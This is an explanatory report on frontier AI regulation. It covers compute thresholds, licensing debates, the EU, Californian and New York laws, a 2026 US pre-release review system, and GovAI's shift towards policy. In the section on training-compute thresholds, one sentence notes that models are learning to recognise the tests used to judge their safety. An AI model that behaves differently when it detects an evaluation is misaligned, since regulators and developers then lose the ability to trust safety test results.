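One country's rules on weights or testing do little if developers can work elsewhere. In August 2023 Robert Trager of GovAI, who had co-written the frontier paper, and several colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The body would check whether a country's oversight of AI met an agreed standard and leave the country to regulate its developers. Other states could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips.

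This proposal addresses competition between states more directly than the others, since a government that relaxed its rules to attract developers would lose trade. The international body also would not have to inspect every laboratory. The threat of lost trade would be weakest against a country whose market or chip industry the others depended on, and the leading AI powers would first have to agree on a standard.

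### Why computing power?

The threat to withhold chips is credible because so few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues compared computing power, or compute, with the other ingredients of AI and found it easier to govern for four reasons:

- It is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts of power, and the data centres that hold such clusters are hard to hide.
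- It is *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it.
- It is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run, but has no comparable measure of a research team's talent.
- Its supply is *concentrated*. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depended on machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

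Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards safer uses, and enforce rules. Some ideas were nearly ready in 2024, such as requiring cloud companies to report very large customers. Others were speculative, including a lock on large training runs that several parties would have to open together, like the locks on nuclear weapons. The authors disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable. They warned that control over compute could invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

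In 2018 Dafoe thought an AI agreement between states would be unusually hard to check. Counting chips would help, but only partly. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but they cannot show whether its machines are training a frontier model or storing photographs, so the owner would still have to report what the machines are doing.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had considered is also based on compute. A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For each token, training takes about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

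For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

This is 10% below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developer would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and with 20 trillion the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. If each chip runs at 30% of its top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assumed, 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to do 10²⁶ operations.

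The two versions of the model would probably be about equally dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore defended thresholds only as a first filter. More compute usually improves performance on the training task, which usually increases a model's abilities, which usually increases risk, but each relationship is only approximate. They wanted a threshold to trigger reports to the government and closer testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer whose model turned out to be harmless could then drop any precautions it had taken. This approach makes sense, but it relies on the same tests that models are learning to recognise.

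The filter also misses some dangers. AlphaFold 2, for example, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold, and a specialised biological model trained with that little computing power could be dangerous.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose, using an invented rate, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below a threshold of 10²⁶. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But chips also get cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. More small companies and universities can then afford to cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

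The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers no existing model may soon cover several. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

Deciding which compute to count is also difficult. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as increasing its training compute five to 20 times. Their advice suits the models of 2024 better than the reasoning models that followed, which developers train much more heavily after the main run.

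Lowering the compute threshold keeps it tied to a level of ability, but also subjects start-ups and academics to regulation. If the regulator raises it instead, they are spared, but models with abilities that seemed alarming a few years earlier are no longer scrutinised. Better knowledge of which models are dangerous, or better defences in society, could justify raising it. Heim and Koessler thought American officials should reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months. Few legislatures work that fast, so a law would have to let a regulator set the threshold.

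## What were the objections to licensing, and what was enacted?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed a law requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model. Lawmakers have adopted much of the rest of the 2023 proposal, usually in a weaker form. Since June 2026 the US government has controlled some releases without a licensing law, which has given critics of licensing new reasons to worry.

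### Concentration of power

Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thought that licensing could create a worse danger than the one its supporters wanted to prevent. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to stop people misusing a model is to keep it from them and offer a restricted service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But whoever holds the full model can do far more with it than the service's customers can. If AI becomes as powerful as the frontier paper warned it could, a few companies, and anyone who robs or bribes their staff, could become more powerful than any state, and the board that issues the licences might be more powerful still.

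Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead. A company that connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and in some cases pass safety checks first. Open models would let outside experts in security and biology build defences with the best tools.

In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek repeated the frontier paper's proposal to counter concentration with subsidies for smaller developers and competition law. These measures could help with prices, but they do little to address Howard's main worry, because a subsidised start-up's customers would also get only a restricted service.

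A better reply is that open weights give the full model to attackers as well as defenders. Whether that does more good than harm depends on how quickly defenders can act. A programmer may be able to find and repair a software flaw in a day with a model's help, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Howard's case is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks and much weaker for engineered diseases.

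He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is true, but staff and thieves can use a model before its release, as the frontier paper had noted. Governments can also regulate both development and use. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that American regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies and also regulate its pilots, its maintenance and the behaviour of its passengers.

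### Could anyone enforce a licence?

A month before the frontier paper came out, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor ever smaller runs, with cooperation from nearly every other country.

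Kapoor and Narayanan's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 Nvidia processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan found, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, but they estimated the real figure was below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They also noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same trend, a model that cost $100 million would cost $10 million after about four years and $1 million after eight and a half.

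They argued that licensing would therefore "at most, buy a few years of time". A supporter could accept this and still think the delay worthwhile, because hospitals could use it to update their software and DNA companies could start screening their orders. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone would use the delay this way, and neither side showed whether they would.

How well licensing works also depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed level of ability or in the newest models. Anderljung and Korinek expected the most advanced models soon to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the number of companies at the frontier would stay small and easy to supervise. Kapoor and Narayanan looked behind the frontier, where each level of ability becomes cheaper to reach every year. Both can be right, in which case a licence could give a government early control over each new danger,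 but that control would not last.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies. Even if nobody could enforce the law, honest start-ups would obey it, so licensing could reduce competition without stopping the criminals it was aimed at. They were particularly worried about thousands of products depending on one model, since an attacker who found a weakness in it could exploit them all. They preferred to have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models.

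### What a regulator would need to know

Even if a government could find every developer, it would still need a test that distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubted that regulators could write one. A car's crash test works because it imitates the accidents that cars have. A foundation model has no single use, and its developers may not know most of its uses when they finish training it, so regulators have no obvious equivalent of a crash to imitate.

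Updates make this harder because developers change their models often, and a change can introduce a new risk or remove an old one. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has begun to let makers agree some future updates in advance. Guha and colleagues expected this to be more difficult for frontier models, which do many more things than a medical device.

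The FDA's pace is another problem. Its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the largest training runs would more than triple in size during such a review. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell also found several reasons to think that a simplistic copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

Guha and colleagues also questioned whether licensing had the right target. A widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that chatbots could point students without scientific training towards pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. They suggested that a government worried about biological weapons might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. Their comparison is a useful warning about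 the models of 2023 but weak evidence about later ones.

Anderljung and Korinek had already answered part of this objection by proposing safety cases, which would spare the regulator from designing every test itself. The regulator would still need staff who can spot a bad safety case, and they are expensive. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that the American government's centre for testing AI has a budget of roughly $10 million. By comparison, Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a pay package of €190 million.

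The Stanford group behind much of this criticism was less hostile to regulation than its article may suggest. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommended incident reports and outside audits under government oversight. These would let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without hiring many people. Anderljung and his co-authors had also wanted governments to gather information and develop standards before deciding on licences. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether it was sensible to prepare for licensing.

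American law also constrains licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the constitutional right to free speech may give models some protection but would not rule out regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because due process protects such interests from arbitrary decisions. A licensing system would also have to satisfy the ordinary rules on what an agency may do and how courts review it.

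### Is "frontier" a loaded word?

Some critics objected to the term "frontier AI" as well as the policy. When the British government organised its 2023 AI safety summit around the term, Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined it and that ministers had let the industry set the agenda. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) quotes his complaint and traces the word's history. Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in 2024 that people should reject the term, partly because it recalls colonial settlement, in which "the frontier" was land where other people already lived.

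The proposals do not depend on the word "frontier". It flatters the companies it describes by making them sound like explorers, and it may draw attention away from older and cheaper AI systems that already harm people. But a legislator who agreed with Helfrich could change the name without changing any of the duties. The EU regulates much the same models under the name "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

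### What the companies did when the bills came

Critics had good reason to suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* records. Microsoft's president soon made a similar request. Kapoor and Narayanan called this lobbying an attempt at capture. Guha and colleagues attributed the frontier paper's licensing proposals to "OpenAI researchers", although most of its authors worked elsewhere.

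The large companies mostly did not welcome the bills that followed, which is evidence against the claim that they wanted strict rules to keep out rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models but did not require a licence. Anthropic asked for weaker terms, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

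The companies were more divided over milder measures. Anthropic endorsed California's next bill, SB 53, while OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and Meta refused. In New York, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act.

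This record counts against the simple charge that the industry wanted licences as a barrier to entry. OpenAI in particular supported licensing while it was only an idea and opposed stricter rules once legislators might pass them. The record fits better with another kind of regulatory capture, in which companies accept rules that resemble what they already do and resist rules that would let an outsider overrule them. Anthropic is a partial exception because, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it argued in 2026 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

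### The American reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first binding American measure that resembled the frontier paper's proposals. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the paper had considered. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, protection against theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities.

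The order gave officials information but little power to act on it. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that it was unclear what the government could do if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They found several powers that the government might interpret broadly enough to use, but none was designed for this purpose.

The duty lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not need Congress's approval because the duty rested on an executive order.

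### The European rules

The EU put its rules into legislation, which is harder to undo. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

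The Act leaves the details of how to do all this to a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can choose to sign. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies should manage risk internally. Signatories promise to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, to test for it, and in many cases to let independent evaluators test too. These promises closely match the standards Anderljung and his co-authors proposed two years earlier.

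A company can refuse to sign the code, but must then show another way that it obeys the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. In the frontier paper's terms, this is enforcement by a supervisor. A developer does not need the Commission's permission before release.

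### California and New York

California came close to enacting a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Guha and colleagues later made a similar objection to licensing rules based on computing power.

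Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each company decides for itself how much risk of such an incident is acceptable.

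SB 53 also addresses two of the earlier objections, with mixed success. It counts the computing power used in later training as well as the main run, so it suits newer reasoning models. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small firms avoid them. Guha and colleagues had warned against this kind of rule when they criticised a federal bill that would have licensed only companies with many users, pointing out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

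New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

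The table compares these laws with the parts of the 2023 proposal.

| Part of the 2023 proposal | US federal government | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Voluntary | Legal duties, with a voluntary code for the details | Companies write their own and must follow them | Much as in California |
| Information for the government | Compulsory from 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Notice of large models, and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Incident reports within 72 hours |
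| Outside testing | Voluntary | Expected of many models under the code | Companies disclose whether they used it | Much as in California |
| Penalties from a supervisor | None specific to frontier models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| A licence before release | None in law | None | None | None |

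Both state laws face federal opposition. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a state law would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, so the executive order cannot do it alone.

### Licensing in practice

Trump had promised to keep the government out of AI companies' way, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a system for examining advanced models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing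 them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

Ten days later the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as formally a ban on use by foreigners, but the public lost access to both models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

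In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because every developer now knew what might happen if it refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the political right. In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, more cautiously described the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warned that developers could decline to take part.

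The GPT-5.6 incident supports Conner's case more strongly than the Fable incident. Anthropic had not needed permission to launch Fable, which was already on public release when the government acted, so the intervention was closer to a product recall. GPT-5.6 looks much more like licensing, since OpenAI held back a planned launch and waited for approval. Two cases do not show that every developer now needs permission, but a company planning a release would be unwise to ignore them.

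The result differs from what Anderljung and his co-authors had in mind. They wanted a wide group of experts to develop the standards, and licences only if weaker regulation proved inadequate. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. He had earlier warned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

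Howard had feared that a licensing board would gain this kind of power. But a licensing law could have set limits that the 2026 system lacks, such as published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. By the end of June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

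### How much of this did GovAI cause?

The clearest evidence of direct influence is in Europe, where Anderljung helped lead the drafting of part of the code. But he was one of several chairs and vice-chairs, hundreds of other people commented on the drafts, and the code had to carry out an Act that legislators had already passed.

In the United States, the evidence of the paper's influence is mostly that later policy resembled it. Biden's order used the paper's threshold three months after the paper appeared. But 10²⁶ operations was also an obvious round number just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time, and Altman had asked Congress for licensing two months before the paper. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, a separate organisation, co-sponsored SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of Guha's sceptical article, helped lead the expert group that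 Newsom consulted before SB 53, so California's law may owe as much to licensing's critics as to its supporters.

GovAI's 2021 review of existing powers covered both the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting duty, and export controls, which Trump's officials used against Anthropic. GovAI had correctly identified powers that two very different governments would use, but both already had lawyers who knew those powers well.

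## Why did GovAI's work change?

Between about 2020 and 2022, GovAI's researchers began to write more about what governments and companies should do in the next few years, and in 2023 they focused that advice on the most capable AI models. Governments' growing desire to regulate AI best explains the move towards policy, and progress in language models the narrower focus that followed. Funding, independence from Oxford and ties to AI companies also mattered, but mostly because they affected how much GovAI could do and who worked with it.

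### The order of events

GovAI had already chosen its new subjects when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and made large language models famous. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, published on 1 August 2022, Anderljung called for more rigorous work on what governments and AI laboratories should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The new team would begin with computing power, the internal governance of companies, and regulation. It planned to ask whether computing power could help identify high-risk systems, and whether regulators should target foundation models. It also suggested studying how outside experts could scrutinise the most powerful models without spreading those models' capabilities.

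The team's three members kept to this plan. Heim wrote about compute thresholds, Schuett wrote about company practice, and Anderljung led the frontier paper. The announcement came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have given them the idea. But the announcement did not mention licences or criteria for stopping a release, so the detailed proposals probably came later.

Policy was already a large part of GovAI's work in 2021. Its publication list for that year has seven works under political science and international relations and six under law and policy.

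| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Dafoe describes how research can prepare people for later decisions |
| 2021 | Dafoe joins DeepMind, and GovAI leaves Oxford |
| 2022 | Anderljung spends much of the year working for the British government |
| 1 August 2022 | GovAI announces its policy team |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 17 April 2023 | An official at GovAI's largest funder publishes 12 policy ideas, including licences |
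| July 2023 | Anderljung and 23 co-authors publish the frontier paper |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first global AI Safety Summit |

### Progress in language models

If progress in language models changed GovAI's work, its research should have narrowed as it became clearer what advanced AI would look like. This fits what Anderljung told 80,000 Hours in July 2023. When asked whether the field still lacked policies that were ready to use, he said this was true "much less so than it was in the past".

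One of his reasons was technical. If language models keep improving steadily with more computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, the systems to worry about are very large models, only a handful of companies can build them, and a regulator knows roughly how they will do it. A few years earlier, it was much less clear which systems to worry about, and Dafoe had wanted researchers to prepare for three quite different pictures of advanced AI.

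The timing also fits, since OpenAI's researchers published their scaling laws for language models in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, and GovAI's plans date from August 2022.

ChatGPT mainly changed GovAI's audience, making officials newly willing to read its proposals. Anderljung said that AI policy had gone better over the previous six months than he had expected, and he gave most of the credit to ChatGPT. Many more people now thought that AI mattered, and more of them appreciated how little anyone understood it.

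Officials had started asking for rules, and rules have to contain tests and standards. This explains GovAI's work on tests and standards better than ChatGPT's fame does. The attention ChatGPT drew could just as easily have sent GovAI back to studying races, as its researchers had done for years. Anderljung's main worry about ChatGPT's effects was that more people now wanted to build AI, and that Google and Microsoft would be "at each other's throats".

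### Governments with questions

In 2021, before most of GovAI's move towards policy had happened, Anderljung explained the reasons for it. GovAI had just announced its departure from Oxford on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. A reader asked whether it would still study regulation. Anderljung replied that most of its work so far had been "fairly foundational", but that more of it had offered fairly concrete advice in the past year or two. He gave three reasons: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of GovAI's researchers wanted to do more policy work.

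This is probably the best single piece of evidence about the causes, because he could not have adjusted his answer to fit the events of 2023. He also linked to examples, including Cihon's paper on standards, the Windfall Clause, the review of American powers over AI, and a submission to a European consultation on AI policy.

In the same reply, Anderljung called GovAI's policy work "fairly (small c) conservative" and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that his main request to governments was proper regulation of frontier models. Demand from officials can explain why GovAI gave more advice, but the rapid improvement of the models better explains why the advice became so much firmer.

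Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister, advising on the country's approach to regulating AI. He launched GovAI's policy team that year. He has not said that the secondment inspired the team, but the job must have shown him what officials wanted to know.

By July 2023 he thought much of AI policy had become a matter of asking "What's a good version of X?" when a government or company already planned to do X. This favours research that helps carry out existing plans. An official who has to draft a rule next month can use a list of tests but can do very little with the finding that enmity makes races more dangerous, even if that finding is true and more important.

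GovAI's publications from the following months show the demand. GovAI lists seven pieces of written policy advice from January 2023 to March 2024, a category missing from its 2021 list. Most answered official requests for comment, including ones from the White House's science office and a British review of computing power. Korinek gave evidence to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs, and in January 2024 GovAI joined the American government's consortium on AI safety.

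The British summit explains some of what GovAI did in the second half of 2023. Garfinkel and Heim published advice on what the summit should try to achieve, and GovAI offered remarks at the event. The summit came too late to have caused the frontier paper, which appeared four months earlier.

GovAI helped create some of this demand as well as responding to it. A researcher who spends a year advising a government on regulation may leave behind officials who want more advice on it.

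### The exit from Oxford

GovAI left Oxford because Dafoe took a job at DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment. Its leaders decided to set up an independent non-profit. They had already considered this because a non-profit would have much less administration, and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

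If independence changed GovAI's research, the change should have come after the move. When it relaunched, GovAI said that its core research would "remain largely the same" and that it would explore doing more policy advice. But in the report for 2021, Garfinkel presented the plan to do more policy development as a result of GovAI's new flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. The policy team started within a year, and its new staff could work in Oxford, in the San Francisco Bay Area or remotely.

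The order of events fits this explanation, but the new freedom does not explain why GovAI chose one subject over another. GovAI could have used it to hire historians, for example. It had also already written about policy while it was part of the university, as Anderljung's examples from 2021 show.

Independence probably mattered most for GovAI's size. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had housed GovAI, stayed at Oxford. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty barred it from hiring or raising money starting in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. If GovAI had stayed too, it might have been unable to hire a policy team even if it wanted one.

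### Did new staff bring new subjects?

GovAI's early reputation rested on its political scientists, and lawyers and policy specialists wrote several of its best-known later papers. The staff lists do not indicate that one group replaced the other.

In May 2024, GovAI named eight core researchers. Five, Garfinkel, Anderljung, Trager, Korinek and Dreksler, had been on the core team when GovAI relaunched, and a sixth, Schuett, had been an affiliate. Only Heim and Sam Manning, an economist, were new. Heim had by then moved to the think tank RAND but was still affiliated with GovAI. Schuett was the only lawyer among the eight. The nine visiting research scholars included two more lawyers, but also a machine-learning researcher, a former American diplomat and a former British Treasury official.

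Many of the same people had changed subject. Eoghan Stafford, the first author of the model of a race to deploy a risky technology, wrote to the White House's science office in 2023 to recommend testing advanced AI models for their usefulness to autocrats. Trager, his co-author on the race model, helped write the frontier paper. Garfinkel went from studying the offence-defence balance to working on the survey about what AI companies should do. GovAI's staff list for 2026 still includes Garfinkel, Anderljung, Trager and Dreksler.

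New recruits added skills that the later work needed. Heim arrived on a three-month fellowship with little experience, and within about two years governments were regularly asking his advice on computing power. But when Anderljung announced the policy team, its first subjects closely matched its members' specialisms, so it is hard to say whether GovAI recruited people for subjects it had already chosen or chose subjects that suited the people it had.

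The people who left may have affected the work more than those who arrived. Leung, O'Keefe and Barnhart, who had led GovAI's applied research, were all at AI companies by the time they helped lead the frontier paper. The paper was a collaboration between many institutions, but five of its six lead authors, and nine of its 24 authors overall, had been on GovAI's core team or its list of affiliates at the relaunch. Only four still gave GovAI as an affiliation when Anderljung and colleagues published the paper.

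### Who paid for the work?

GovAI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds AI safety among other causes, so it has good reason to pay attention to that funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, worth about $13 million in total. It recommended a $3 million grant in May 2023, a year in which GovAI spent $3.9 million.

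The funder came to favour policies like those in the frontier paper shortly before the paper appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote around 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that much had changed since then. He wanted the United States to require a licence to develop frontier models, and to make developers test them with help from an independent auditor, protect them from theft and report certain incidents. Three months later, the frontier paper discussed all of these measures.

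The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser stressed that these were his personal opinions and that none of the ideas were his own. Experts had already started drafting details for most of them. GovAI's policy team had chosen computing power and the regulation of foundation models more than eight months earlier, and a paper with 24 authors was probably well under way by April 2023. The funder may instead have got the ideas from researchers.

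GovAI also departed from Muehlhauser's list. He left out new international institutions because he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be feasible and effective. In August 2023 Trager and his colleagues proposed one, an international body that would certify countries. Muehlhauser also wanted a licence for large clusters of chips and a way to shut them down quickly, while the frontier paper did not propose government control of computing power.

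The grants did not prescribe a position either. Good Ventures is a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Its *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* gives the purpose of the $3 million as general support and describes GovAI's work only as research and developing talent. Its *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, which records a further $2.8 million, uses almost the same wording. Only one of the ten grants on Open Philanthropy's list has a policy subject in its title. That grant paid $50,532, less than half a percent of the total, for a workshop on compute strategy.

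A funder that gives general grants still has some influence, since it can support organisations whose direction it already likes and let others shrink. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also sat on GovAI's advisory board. GovAI's managers recognised the risk of relying on a few donors, and in 2024 they planned to hire a full-time fundraiser to find more.

The funders probably had no settled agenda to impose before ChatGPT. In October and November 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with relevant knowledge how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The researchers ran it because they thought a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back. Open Philanthropy paid for much of GovAI's growth, but there is little evidence that it chose what GovAI worked on.

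### Working with AI companies

The forum reader who asked about regulation in 2021 was worried because GovAI planned for Dafoe to co-lead the organisation while also holding his new job at DeepMind. Rules on AI companies could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, so the reader saw a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about such rules.

Anderljung agreed that the problem needed care, and said GovAI had not yet decided how to manage it. He expected a board on which no one sector, whether industry, policy or academia, held a majority. He also expected people with a clear conflict of interest to stay out of the relevant decisions, for example if GovAI wanted to rank companies by how responsibly they behaved.

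By the relaunch, Dafoe was an adviser rather than a co-leader. Under GovAI's *Conflict of interest* policy, staff and affiliates should withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict, and should not offer an opinion if the conflict is strong. GovAI said it was not accepting money from private companies at the time. The reader suggested banning such money permanently, because even the hope of a future donation might influence researchers. When the reader later asked about a donor GovAI had named by mistake, GovAI removed the name but confirmed the donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

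These rules suit decisions about a particular candidate or paper, but they are much less useful for choosing what to study, since that choice emerges from years of conversation among colleagues and friends. Dafoe chaired the advisory board while working at DeepMind. Two other members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were also on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

Company ties don't seem to have caused the move towards policy. By Anderljung's account, it began a year or two before Dafoe's appointment. The advice was also less friendly than companies seeking favourable treatment would have wanted. "Frontier AI Regulation" said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and Anderljung himself wanted licences.

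Company ties more plausibly affected what the proposals contained. In 2023 a few companies had much of the practical knowledge about testing advanced models, so anyone writing about testing had good reason to work with their staff. Those staff also had to be willing to put their names to the paper, which would be much easier for an OpenAI employee if it explained how to test a model than if it argued that OpenAI should slow down. No document shows that GovAI avoided a subject to please a company, but this kind of influence would rarely leave a written record.

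Close contact may also have made GovAI's researchers more trusting. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that fears of regulatory capture were "a bit overblown", and that the leaders of some frontier companies believed their own warnings. Those leaders may well have been sincere, but an executive can fear AI and still oppose a particular bill, as several companies later did.

### A plan to be ready

Dafoe thought researchers should deliberately build influence with decision-makers. He explained why in September 2020, using what he called the asset-decision model of research.

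In the model's first stage, research should produce *assets* that will later help people make good decisions. In the second, people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state make very important decisions. Assets include written answers to questions, competent advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and the contacts and reputation that lead powerful people to listen to an expert.

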